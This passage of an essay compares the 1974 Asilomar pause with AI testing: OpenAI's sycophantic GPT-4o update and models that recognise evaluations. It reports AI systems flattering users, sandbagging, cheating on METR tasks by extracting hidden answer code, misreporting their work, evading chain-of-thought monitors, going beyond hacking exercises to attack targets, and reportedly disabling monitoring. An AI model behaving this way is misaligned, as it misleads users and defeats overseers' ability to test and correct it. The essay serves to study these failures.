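The sociologist Sheldon Krimsky, whose history of the controversy Grace draws on heavily, concluded that the few NIH-sponsored experiments left some core questions unanswered. He also found that no programme monitored whether the new organisms infected laboratory workers, although the Asilomar organisers had recommended regular health checks and blood tests.

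Over several years of ordinary research, scientists made a huge number of recombinant organisms and, as Berg recalled, nothing serious happened. This is good evidence that the organisms caused no epidemic, which doctors would have noticed, but weaker evidence that they caused no mild infections among laboratory staff, since nobody was checking for them.

Biologists also learned that bacteria in nature take up foreign DNA all the time. Bernard Davis, a Harvard bacteriologist, had argued in September 1974 that the human gut must already produce new combinations of genes constantly, and that any combination with an advantage would be common by now. He concluded that laboratory versions should die out and, at worst, might infect the people who handled them. The argument looks strong in hindsight, but in 1974 other biologists could fairly doubt its main premise.

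As this evidence accumulated, the NIH relaxed the rules, which it has revised nearly 30 times. By 1995 most recombinant DNA experiments were unregulated, and some had become exercises in good high schools.

### Did the pause buy information or lose time?

Watson thought the scientists had frightened themselves, and recalled spending a couple of years thinking about regulations instead of science. Boyer called the conference counterproductive. Since the danger turned out to be slight, Watson and Boyer can say that the people who worried least predicted the risk most accurately.

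Baltimore's account is more favourable to the pause. He recalled that some scientists at Asilomar thought there was almost no risk, while others thought it very dangerous to continue unchecked. He said the actual risk was at the low end of this range. Many who supported the pause expected the research to prove safe, but thought that even a small chance of an epidemic justified a delay. Grace found no strong evidence that the scientists had come close to disaster, and no strong argument for safety that they should have recognised in advance.

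The halt itself produced little information. It lasted only seven months, from the letter to the conference, and the scientists used it to agree on precautions. They were still largely guessing when it ended. The polyoma results came four years later, while research continued under the NIH rules. A halt with no plan for tests would have left the scientists as ignorant as before, and if they had gone ahead without precautions, they would have learned about any danger from an accident.

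That seems worth a seven-month pause. The stricter delays that followed are harder to defend, though the organisers had always intended to start with tight rules and loosen them as evidence came in. Asilomar also had a lasting benefit. Many biochemists new to the field had been sucking cultures into pipettes by mouth and pouring them down the sink, and the guidelines made them learn safer habits.

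Grace is less sure that the scientists would have stopped for long if the danger had looked greater. Many wanted to get on with their experiments and keep outside regulators away. A significant minority believed that nobody should ever restrict science.

### What the scientists left out

Baltimore opened the conference by ruling out discussion of biological weapons and of genetic engineering, with its ethical and political questions. Krimsky objected that the participants mainly considered the hazards of experiments they wanted to do themselves, and so ignored commercial uses and misuse. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, thinks they should have worried about deliberate release. Critics also complained that the organisers had left out experts in public health and the environment.

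Commercial interests were already involved. Yi reports that Stanford applied for a patent on the basic techniques in November 1974, during the halt, and that Berg knew about the plan. Boyer's efforts to sell the technology led to the founding of Genentech in 1976. Stanford claimed that a patent would help it keep the technology safe, but Yi sees little evidence of effective control in the commercial races that followed.

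The people who would have suffered from a lab escape had almost no say at Asilomar. Science for the People's *Dealing With Experts*, an activist critique from the period, asked how science policy could come to belong to the public. The city of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and MIT, gave the public a role by imposing its own ban on the research and then setting up a review board made up mostly of non-scientists.

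Berg and Baltimore replied that the conference succeeded because it kept to scientific questions, on which scientists might agree within a few days. A later attempt to do the same for stem-cell research failed, apparently because the main disputes were about ethics. This is a good reason to limit a meeting to laboratory safety, but it does not explain why no other meeting took up the questions Asilomar left out.

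### Conditions that made the pause workable

Few laboratories did this research in 1974, and the leading scientists knew one another. The astronomer Martin Rees, who has written about risks from technology, suspects that the small size of the field made a voluntary agreement easier, and that stronger competition and commercial pressure would make one harder today. The NIH also paid for most of the research, so it could make the guidelines a condition of its grants without a new law. Scientists observed the original halt before any such condition existed, so the NIH's funding rules do not explain it.

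Scientists also gave up little by waiting. The technique had no practical applications yet, so no company was losing sales. The committee had asked to delay only a few kinds of experiment, partly to make its request easier to accept. A laboratory that waited did not fall behind its rivals, because they were waiting too. Berg believed that a pause would have been much harder later. He recalled that when Congress took an interest in the research, the prospect of commercial products made people lose interest in a ban.

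Finally, researchers could test much of the hazard on a small scale without exposing the public. They could check in a laboratory whether a weakened strain survived, or give viral DNA to a few mice. Campbell's fear about nitrogen-fixing genes was much harder to test this way, because a small experiment cannot show how a new microbe would change soil across a continent.

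## GPT-4o in April 2025: a fault no release test measured

In 1974 biologists postponed experiments because nobody had measured the risks. OpenAI had many measurements when it updated ChatGPT in April 2025, and most looked good, but none of its release tests measured sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them and put this ahead of truth or good advice. The new version was so sycophantic that OpenAI withdrew it within days.

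### From release to withdrawal

The update changed GPT-4o, the model ChatGPT used at the time. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025), OpenAI wrote that it had been trying to improve the model's default personality. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week.

OpenAI gave the dates in a longer account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Staff watched early usage and feedback over the weekend and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. Late that night they changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that accompany every conversation, and this quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

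OpenAI said that the update flattered users and also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. The company accepted that such behaviour could affect users' mental health. By 30 April, several journalists who wanted to write about the fault had contacted Willison (2025), a programmer who blogs about AI.

### How training on approval rewards flattery

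During training, OpenAI rewards and penalises a model's answers using a score that combines several signals, such as whether an answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it.

The April update added a signal from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. This signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means the answer was bad. But people tend to approve of answers that agree with them. If someone shares a weak business plan, praise may be more likely to earn a thumbs-up than an honest list of the plan's faults.

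A made-up example shows how this can change a model's behaviour. Suppose the other signals put the honest answer 2 points ahead of the flattering one, while user approval puts the flattering one 3 points ahead. If the other signals have 80% of the weight and approval has 20%, the honest answer wins by 1 point (0.8 × 2 − 0.2 × 3). If one change to the training moves the weights to 65% and 35%, the honest answer still wins by 0.25 points. A second change of the same size makes the weights equal, and the flattering answer wins by 0.5 points. Engineers who tested either change alone would have seen the honest answer win.

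OpenAI's early assessment was similar. The company had combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory (information carried over from a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believed that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but OpenAI had no evidence that it did so generally. The company did not publish an experiment that separated these causes, so its explanation is plausible but unproven.

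Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams and Carroll, 2024) warned about this kind of training. Language models trained on approval from simulated users reliably learned to manipulate and deceive to get it. Even when only 2% of the simulated users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else.

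### Good scores and uneasy testers

Before a release, OpenAI runs automated tests that use fixed sets of questions to score the new version on mathematics, coding, personality and general usefulness. The April update generally did well on them, including those that tested behaviour. Separate safety tests could block a release, but they mostly checked whether a malicious user could get harmful help and how the model answered questions on subjects such as suicide and health. A sycophantic model can pass such tests and still harm a well-meaning person who wants advice about a quarrel.

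Experienced staff also talk to each new version, in what OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Some of them thought the April version felt slightly off. According to OpenAI, the company had been discussing sycophancy for some time, but the staff did not explicitly flag it, and some were more worried about the change in tone and style.

Finally, OpenAI ran an A/B test, giving the new version to a small number of users and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The people who tried it seemed to like it. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good numbers because a few testers felt uneasy. It released the update, and later described this as "the wrong call".

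The *New York Times*, which interviewed more than 40 current and former employees, described a clearer warning. The story, reprinted in Khaleej Times as *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, reports that users of the version, named HH, were more likely to come back daily. Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and to validate users in over-the-top language. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions*, managers approved the release despite these concerns because they put engagement first.

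The two accounts seem to disagree about whether anyone named the fault before release. They may partly describe the same complaints, since excessive praise is also a matter of tone. If the employees are right, some people at OpenAI had identified the problem before release but had no measurement of it to weigh against the A/B result.

Willison thought the biggest mistake was trusting automated tests and A/B results over the vibe checks. Bayes' rule supports him, at least with plausible numbers. Suppose that 10% of updates are badly sycophantic. If users like flattery, a sycophantic update might win an A/B test 90% of the time and a sound one 80% of the time. A win then raises the chance of sycophancy from 10% to about 11%. If testers also feel uneasy about 60% of sycophantic updates and 20% of sound ones, their unease triples the odds, raising the chance to about 27%. These figures are invented,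 but as long as flattery pleases users, a good A/B result is no reason to dismiss testers' warnings about it.

### A missing test and a wrong answer

De Havilland's test overestimated how long a Comet cabin would last because an earlier overload had strengthened the test section. OpenAI's A/B test, by contrast, may have measured quite accurately whether people liked the update. OpenAI was falsely reassured because it treated their approval as evidence that the update was good for them.

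A misleading test and a missing test need different remedies. To correct a misleading test, someone has to discover what is wrong with it, and the Comet's engineers had only a partial explanation even after the inquiry. A missing test can be much easier to supply if somebody has already thought of it. *SPINE* (Tang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) cites studies of sycophancy from 2023 and 2024, including one that checked whether a single challenge from the user would make a model abandon its first answer. OpenAI's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. The company had research projects on related problems such as emotional reliance but had not made them part of the release process. Slashdot's *How OpenAI Reacted When Some ChatGPT Users Lost Touch with Reality* mentions that some AI experts were shocked by the lack of full testing.

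OpenAI's partial explanation was that a year earlier it had seen far fewer people using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice. A fault that is only irritating in a coding assistant is more serious when someone is deciding whether to leave a marriage. The company had kept testing for the dangers it already tracked while people began using the product in new ways.

The decision-makers expected a fairly subtle improvement and did not announce it in advance. They learned from the public after the release that they were wrong. They would probably have decided differently had they known, since OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days after completing the release, although bad publicity was also a reason to withdraw it. By that standard they were walking blind, even if some of their colleagues were not.

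### Why the mistake was cheap to correct

Users could see the fault because the excessive praise appeared in ordinary conversations, and they could share examples. If the update had flattered only 2% of users, as in the experiment by Williams and Carroll, the other 98% would have had nothing to complain about, and average ratings would hardly have changed.

OpenAI could also reverse the change, because ChatGPT runs on computers the company controls and it still had the previous version. By contrast, nobody could recover the lead that cars had scattered along the roads.

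The withdrawal did not remove all the sycophancy. The Decoder notes that the restored version, from March, had similar problems. *What OpenAI did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (The Star, 2025), another reprint of the *Times* story, reports that Sam Altman and other leaders had begun to receive puzzling emails in March from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had. The April update made an existing fault more obvious. OpenAI restored the March version quickly, but this could not undo any harm that users had already suffered, and the company did not know how many disturbing conversations were taking place.

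### What OpenAI changed

After the withdrawal, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process. It also said that behavioural problems, including those involving deception or personality, could now block a release even if the A/B results looked good and the only evidence was testers' impressions. It planned an early trial for volunteers, and said it would announce even small updates and explain their known limitations. In its first post, it had also promised to give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction.

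Three months later, OpenAI published sycophancy scores in the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), its safety report on the next major model. OpenAI writes that it scored answers for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward signal in training. On a fixed set of test messages, the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, the standard version of GPT-5 scored 0.052 and the version that reasons before answering scored 0.040 (lower is better). In early trials with real users, the standard version was sycophantic 69% less often than GPT-4o among free users and 75% less often among paying users.

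That is a large improvement, but OpenAI also trained the model to do well on this kind of score. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, welcomes the reduction in obvious flattery but warns that penalising it may eventually teach models subtler flattery that users do not notice. OpenAI's results cannot rule this out, because a scoring system that missed subtle flattery in training would also miss it in testing.

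OpenAI later added tests for emotional reliance, in which a user becomes unhealthily attached to the chatbot. It published the first results in October 2025, in *Addendum to GPT‑5 System Card* (2025), after working with more than 170 mental health experts. The *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) describes a harder version in which a simulated user responds to each of the model's answers over a long conversation. These tests cover some of the most serious consequences of sycophancy, but a model could pass them and still praise bad business plans. The August 2026 card for ChatGPT's new default models, *GPT-5.6* (2026), has no section on sycophancy. OpenAI may still measure it internally, but outsiders cannot compare the new models with the GPT-5 figures.

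The same card shows that OpenAI sometimes releases an update despite a bad test result. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, 90.1% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers complied with the company's safety policy, down from 96.7% for the model it replaced, a decline OpenAI reported as statistically significant. OpenAI released the model anyway, explaining that trials with real users had shown no increase in bad answers and that it would investigate the difference. The test used deliberately difficult cases, so its scores are weak evidence of how the model behaves in ordinary conversations. But long conversations about self-harm are rare, and a trial with real users could easily include too few of them to reveal a change. Unlike in April 2025, OpenAI knew about the warning and published the number.

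### How sycophantic are current models?

Independent researchers have continued to find sycophancy in models from many companies. In March 2026, *Science* published a study of 11 AI systems by Myra Cheng of Stanford University and her colleagues. The systems affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, according to ScienceAlert's *AI Is Giving You Bad Advice to Make You Feel Validated*. The researchers also used posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. KIOS's *AI's a suck up* (2026) reports that when the forum had decided the poster was wrong, the systems still sided with the poster 51% of the time. A random sample of posts would show a smaller gap between the systems and people, because the researchers picked posts where the forum had already judged against the poster.

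The team also had about 2,400 people discuss personal conflicts with a chatbot. Those who used an overly affirming one were afterward more convinced they were right and less willing to repair the relationship, yet people trusted and preferred such chatbots. Making the wording more neutral without changing the content made no difference. So a company that removed only the gushing language, which had made the April update easy to spot, might leave much of the harm in place.

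Tang and colleagues tested newer models in September 2026. In conversations of up to 25 turns, they had a language model play a confidently mistaken user who never gives in and makes up a new argument after each reply. In one set of 100 conversations, the user believed something false, such as that traffic lights detect cars by their weight. In another, the user assumed a stereotype was true. The table gives the percentage of conversations in which the tested model eventually endorsed the user's view or, in a few cases, failed to give the correct answer in the first place.

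| Model | False fact, within 5 turns | False fact, within 25 turns | Stereotype, within 5 turns | Stereotype, within 25 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 97% | 41% | 62% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 50% | 92% | 30% | 55% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 42% | 74% | 9% | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 25% | 65% | 0% | 20% |

Few real users would argue the same false point for 25 turns, so these figures don't estimate how often models give way in everyday use. The judge was also an AI model, Claude Sonnet 5, which may have favoured itself, though a human who checked 100 of its verdicts agreed with 88% of them. The most useful result is that the length of the conversation matters. A company that tested GPT-5.6 Terra on stereotypes for five turns would have found no failures in 100 conversations, but 20 if it had continued to 25 turns. A sycophancy test that stops too soon can therefore give false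 reassurance about the long conversations in which vulnerable users are most at risk.

The researchers also checked the written reasoning of models that reveal it. In 50% to 89% of the analysed cases where a model gave in, depending on the model, its reasoning still contained the correct position. DeepSeek V4 Pro, for example, gave in about the traffic lights on the twelfth turn, although it had identified agreement as a lie in its reasoning. A test of factual knowledge would have missed this failure, because the model could still produce the right answer.

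## AI models that can tell when they are being tested

OpenAI's sycophancy scores indicate how a model behaves in ordinary conversations only if it treats a tester's messages as it would treat a user's. Almost every safety test of an AI model depends on the same condition, and frontier models are getting better at distinguishing tests from ordinary use. De Havilland's test cabin differed physically from the cabins in service, but an AI model can behave differently under test even when it is identical to the one on sale.

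A model shows evaluation awareness when it recognizes, or appears to recognize, that someone is testing it. Researchers usually look for this in the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before it answers. *How we measure alignment*, a December 2026 post from OpenAI, lists clues that capable models notice, such as inconsistent replies from a software tool, artificial data, or an obstacle that seems designed to provoke a particular response. A setting that looked realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next.

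### Why a pass becomes weaker evidence

O'Brien's *Evaluation Awareness* warns policymakers that a model that recognises a test might hide a dangerous ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, or might act more cooperatively than usual. Better behaviour during a test need not be deceptive, however. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 generally behaved unusually well after noticing a test. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, the company suspected that noticing the test made the model pay more attention to its ethical principles. The motive matters a great deal for predicting what a model will do later, but whether or not the model means to deceive, the tester sees better behaviour than users may get.

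The earlier Bayes example shows how much this can weaken a test. With the more accurate test, safe systems passed 95% of the time and unsafe ones 20%, so a pass lowered a 10% chance of danger to 2.3%. Suppose that an unsafe model passes as often as a safe one whenever it recognises the test. If it recognises the test half the time, it passes 57.5% of the time overall, and a pass lowers the chance of danger only to 6.3%. If it always recognises the test, a pass leaves the chance at 10%.

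### Apollo and OpenAI's 2025 study

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deception, published a study on whether training could stop models from acting covertly, for example by secretly breaking a rule or deliberately failing a test. They taught two OpenAI reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, to consider a set of written principles against such behaviour before acting. In tests across more than 180 situations unlike those in the training, o3's rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

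But the models' reasoning often mentioned that they might be under test. The researchers therefore varied how aware the models were of being tested. Models acted covertly less often when they believed they were being tested than when they did not. The researchers could not rule out that some of the fall from 13% to 0.4% came from models recognising the tests. In an experimental training run, the rate at which a model voiced awareness of being tested rose from 2% to 20.6%.

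In a later post on this kind of reasoning, OpenAI acknowledged that current models' awareness of being tested had already influenced their results on alignment tests, including o3's. A developer who looked only at the rate of covert actions would have seen it fall thirtyfold, but could not have known how much of that improvement would carry over to real use.

### How often models voice awareness in 2026

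OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report for the flagship model OpenAI released on 3 September, gives the most detailed recent figures. Apollo tested a nearly final version of the model for three days in situations designed to tempt it into deception or sabotage. OpenAI separately replayed its own staff's coding tasks with both Astra and its previous leading model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

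| Model | Setting | Share of runs in which the reasoning voiced awareness of a test |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's replay of staff coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's replay of staff coding tasks | 9.6% |
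| Several models | The same coding tasks when staff first set them | 0.76% |

The rates vary with the setting, so no single number describes how aware Astra is. The last row shows that models occasionally suspect a test during real work. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction, because Astra showed so much awareness of being tested and Apollo had so little time. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) mentions a case, reported by Anthropic, in which an outside evaluator went further and declined to issue any alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the tests.

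*Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* (Chow, 2026) reports research in which Chinese models went from almost no evaluation awareness to nearly the level of American models within a few months. DeepSeek's V4 Pro, for instance, wrote in its reasoning that a scenario was probably fictional.

Some tests are also easier to recognise than others. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that measures both how well a model spots tests and how easily models spot a particular test. The second measurement is more useful in practice to developers, who can repair or discard the tests that models recognise most often.

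### Does recognition change behaviour?

Evidence is mixed on whether AI models behave better when they can tell they are being tested. In a test called Respecting Warnings, an AI agent runs into a barrier, such as a message denying it access, and should stop instead of looking for a way round. OpenAI's Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how six models behaved in this test and in similar situations during real use. According to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026), all six did worse in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, although they voiced awareness of being tested far more often there.

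The researchers explain the result by what the models thought the test was for. Models that guessed correctly respected the warning 61.3% of the time. Those that thought they were being tested on resisting planted malicious instructions respected it only 22.8% of the time, perhaps because the warning then looked like a trick. The tests matched real cases only approximately, and six models is a small sample. Still, the result means a developer cannot correct for test awareness by assuming that models always behave somewhat worse in real use than in tests. OpenAI adds that the models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking them.

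*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* cites 2026 work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that a reasoning model's statement that it is being tested has little effect on its behaviour. That seems to conflict with Apollo and OpenAI's result for o3. Both may be right, since the paper also cites a finding that recognising a test and acting on that recognition are separate abilities. A model could have only the first, and a newer model could acquire the second.

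A small experiment from November 2026 suggests that this may have happened between two versions of Anthropic's Claude Fable model. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave both versions a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut, with and without a line telling them that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.1 took the shortcut in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it, while Fable 5.2's rate fell from 34% to 7%. The experiment took a couple of days and used a single, rather artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

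The same post describes how easily a tester can dismiss a warning. Fable 5.2 hardly ever cheated on most of the author's other tasks, so the author at first assumed that an automatic grader's reports of cheating were mistakes. The model's explanations looked innocent, but closer inspection showed that it had misstated the numbers its own code used.

### METR's three answers

Testing can also fail when a model tries to score well without doing the task as intended. METR, a non-profit organisation that measures what AI agents can do, ran into this problem with GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026. METR (2026) counts a model as cheating if it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a forbidden strategy. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer.

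The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave them out | about 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | Estimate lies far outside the tasks' reliable range |

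Counting every cheating attempt as a failure could make Sol look less capable than it is, because it might have solved some of the tasks honestly. Counting them as successes gives it credit for finding flaws in METR's tasks, which may not help with real work. Leaving them out removed all the data for several of the long tasks that reveal most about a highly capable model, which is why the interval became so wide. METR did not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* compares the result to a bathroom scale that shows 130 pounds for someone barefoot and over 3,000 for the same person in boots.

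METR still reached a conclusion, using other test scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend. These suggested that Sol was not far ahead of existing models, so METR did not believe the model could fully automate AI research. The evaluation was not fully independent, because OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication. METR says the review did not change its conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

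Sol cheated and concealed misbehaviour fairly openly, and OpenAI caught and reported it, so METR thought that OpenAI would probably catch worse tendencies too. METR would worry more if future models showed far fewer faults, since they might have learned to avoid detection. The manager in Karnofsky's story, by contrast, was reassured by a falling number of incidents. A good record is therefore hard to interpret, because models that had really improved would also show fewer faults. METR thinks that outsiders cannot tell the two apart with ordinary tests before release and would need deep access to a company's internal systems.

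### What OpenAI reported about Astra's reasoning

Most of these awareness figures depend on models writing down what they notice. A written chain of thought also lets a monitor, usually a second AI model, look for signs of misconduct that the final answer does not reveal. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published with its new model Astra, reported a decline in monitorability, meaning that monitors were less able to detect misbehaviour from what Astra wrote.

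Much of the decline came from shorter reasoning. Astra tends to write less reasoning than Sol, and sometimes almost none, so it often leaves out the evidence a monitor needs. When the two models' reasoning was equally long, most of the gap disappeared in several tests but remained in others. Astra can also do much more than earlier models without writing any reasoning.

OpenAI also measured how well models could control their written reasoning when told to, for example by using only lower-case letters. In reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens (words or pieces of words), Astra succeeded 60.9% of the time, compared with 16.1% for Sol and 1.7% for GPT-5.5. OpenAI considers this ability undesirable because people then have less reason to trust that the reasoning is a faithful record. When testers told Astra to avoid detection, it could underperform on tests without the monitors noticing, and it sometimes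 got through sabotage exercises unnoticed.

OpenAI notes that its findings about evasion come largely from tests in which it pushed the model to evade monitoring. But in some cases Astra tried to evade a monitor simply because it knew the monitor was there, which Sol did not do. Monitors with access to Astra's actions as well as its reasoning did much better, and the most sensitive of them had a rate of undetected sabotage close to zero. OpenAI also found no sign that Astra could hide complicated reasoning inside innocent-looking text.

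OpenAI was confident enough to release Astra because the model respected restrictions more often than Sol in its alignment tests. Those results are weaker evidence than they seem, because some of the tests rely on monitors that read the chain of thought, and Astra recognises tests more often than its predecessor. If a future model voices less awareness of being tested, testers will also have to ask whether it notices fewer tests or just writes less. Brevity cannot explain Astra's increase, since Astra writes less than its predecessor.

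Fortune (2026) spoke to outside safety experts about reports that Astra used a design called looped Transformers. They worried less about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and taking it further, until nobody could follow a model's reasoning. OpenAI was quite confident that the design had not caused Astra's greater control over its reasoning, but it had not found the cause. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, told reporters that "progress in intelligence does not guarantee progress in alignment", according to CNA's *OpenAI launches new Astra model amid growing scrutiny over agents' safety*. OpenAI later found that a newer version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests, as quoted by the blogger thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*.

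### Looking inside the model

If a model's words don't reliably show what it has detected, researchers can examine its internal activity instead. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025 and found patterns of activity associated with ideas such as fake or suspicious content. These patterns had grown stronger during training, and they also appeared when the model read a series of emails designed to elicit blackmail.

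Anthropic then suppressed the patterns while the model worked, a technique known as activation steering. The model mentioned being tested much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more, but it still behaved at least as well as earlier Claude models. Transformer quotes Anthropic's conclusion that awareness accounted for "a portion, but not all" of the improvement. The experiment therefore separated some of the real improvement from the effect of the test, which the score alone could not do.

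The method works only if researchers find the right patterns, and a model may recognise a test in ways that they have not identified. In another experiment, Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when tested, and showed that steering made it behave during a test as it did with users. This is encouraging, but they knew what they were looking for. Outside testers also need access to a model's internals, which companies rarely give. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by thezvi, reports that in November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including the interpretability company Goodfire. Apollo, another of the four, planned to have six people work inside OpenAI for four months and to publish two reports.

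### Making the test look real

Another approach is to give models fewer clues that they are being tested. OpenAI replayed 54,218 real coding tasks from its staff, keeping the earlier conversation unchanged and having each model produce the next turn. Another AI model simulated the software tools' replies. Astra received 34 flags for serious misconduct (0.063% of tasks), and Sol received 73 (0.135%). Serious misconduct includes deleting stored data without permission and disabling monitoring systems.

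OpenAI checked how realistic the replay was by showing an AI judge the real record of a task beside Astra's simulated one and asking which was real. The judge chose the simulated record 42.6% of the time. A perfect imitation would be chosen 50% of the time, so the simulation was good but detectable. OpenAI also repeated its comparison of Astra and Sol without the cases in which either model had voiced awareness of being tested, and Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags.

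This is some of the better evidence that Astra really had improved, but it has two weaknesses. First, removing the cases in which a model said it had noticed the simulation leaves in any in which it noticed but did not say so. Kumari, in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, reports that Anthropic has the same concern about its own models and thinks they may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe. Second, OpenAI's monitor judged misconduct from the chain of thought, and Astra's chain of thought reveals less than Sol's, so some of the fall in flags may be because the monitor missed more misconduct.

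### How much a thousand clean runs can rule out

Even a perfectly realistic test says little about rare failures. Suppose a model fails with probability p each time someone uses it, and a tester makes n independent runs. The chance of seeing no failure at all is (1 − p)^n. To find the usual 95% upper limit, set this equal to 0.05 and solve for p:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n).

If 1,000 runs produce no failures, the tester can reasonably reject failure rates above p = 0.00299, or about 0.3%, because at any higher rate a clean result would happen less than one time in twenty. This limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of runs. A rate of 0.3% would mean about 3,000 failures in a million uses, but the tester cannot tell from these runs whether the true number is that high or zero. To bring the limit down to one failure in a million, the tester would need about three million clean runs.

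In one of Apollo's simulated research tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, or 0.17%. If that is the true rate, a tester would have had about an 18% chance of seeing no falsification in 1,000 runs and an 84% chance in 100 runs. Apollo gave GPT-5.6 Sol only 100 runs, but that was enough to detect the behavior because Sol falsified the labels in 36 of them.

A thousand runs of one scenario may also be no guide to how the model behaves in others. Even fewer runs are useful if the model can tell it is being tested. Suppose a model voices this awareness in 50.6% of runs, as Astra did in Apollo's tests at maximum effort, and a cautious tester ignores those runs. Of 1,000 runs without a failure, 494 are left, and the upper limit on the failure rate doubles to about 0.6%, or 6,000 failures in a million uses.

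On 9 September OpenAI amended its account of Astra's alignment tests to make a similar point. When a forbidden target was planted near extremely difficult hacking problems, Astra never attacked it, while Sol mounted a substantial attack in 55.4% of runs. OpenAI added that the lack of failures in its tests did not show that Astra would be reliable in other settings.

### Tests that still gave warnings

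When a model can tell that it is being tested, its successes are more reliable evidence of its abilities than its failures, provided that the testers have checked for cheating. The model can hide an ability it has, but it cannot succeed at a task without some way to do it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, spent five months building a simulated company network that it expected no model released in 2026 to break into. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. AISI described such results as a minimum estimate of what the models can do.

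AISI also found dangerous behaviour in GPT-6 Astra before its release. AISI gave the model difficult hacking exercises in which internet access seemed to have been left on by accident, and simulated everything beyond the exercise. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went outside the exercise and took malicious action against simulated targets. Some of these runs involved supply-chain attacks, in which an attacker plants harmful code in software that other people use. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, Astra took malicious action outside the exercise in only 2 of 500 runs.

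On 28 September, UK AISI reported that Astra did this more often than earlier OpenAI models. Financial Express' *AI can explain how it 'thinks'* reports that Astra completed attacks in 29.2% of runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 6.3%. The difference from the earlier 12% probably reflects a different version of the test or a different way of counting. Both sets of figures support stating the limits of a task explicitly.

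Awareness of being tested also makes bad behaviour harder to interpret. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and sometimes correctly identified mistakes in the simulation. If it attacked only because it believed nothing was real, the result would be much weaker evidence of how it would act on real systems. AISI was still investigating this. But models from other companies had wrongly described parts of their surroundings as simulated before real intrusions, so even a model that attacks only what it believes is fake can do real harm.

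Later in September, OpenAI cancelled the planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra, the clearest sign that tests can still change a decision. Engadget's *OpenAI's agents disabled their own safety monitoring systems* says the model had reportedly shown more deception than its predecessors in internal tests. Reuters, relaying a *Wall Street Journal* report, said the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. Outsiders cannot judge how bad the results were without the test figures. But if the reports are right, OpenAI was not walking blind in this case, because it received a warning in time and acted on it.

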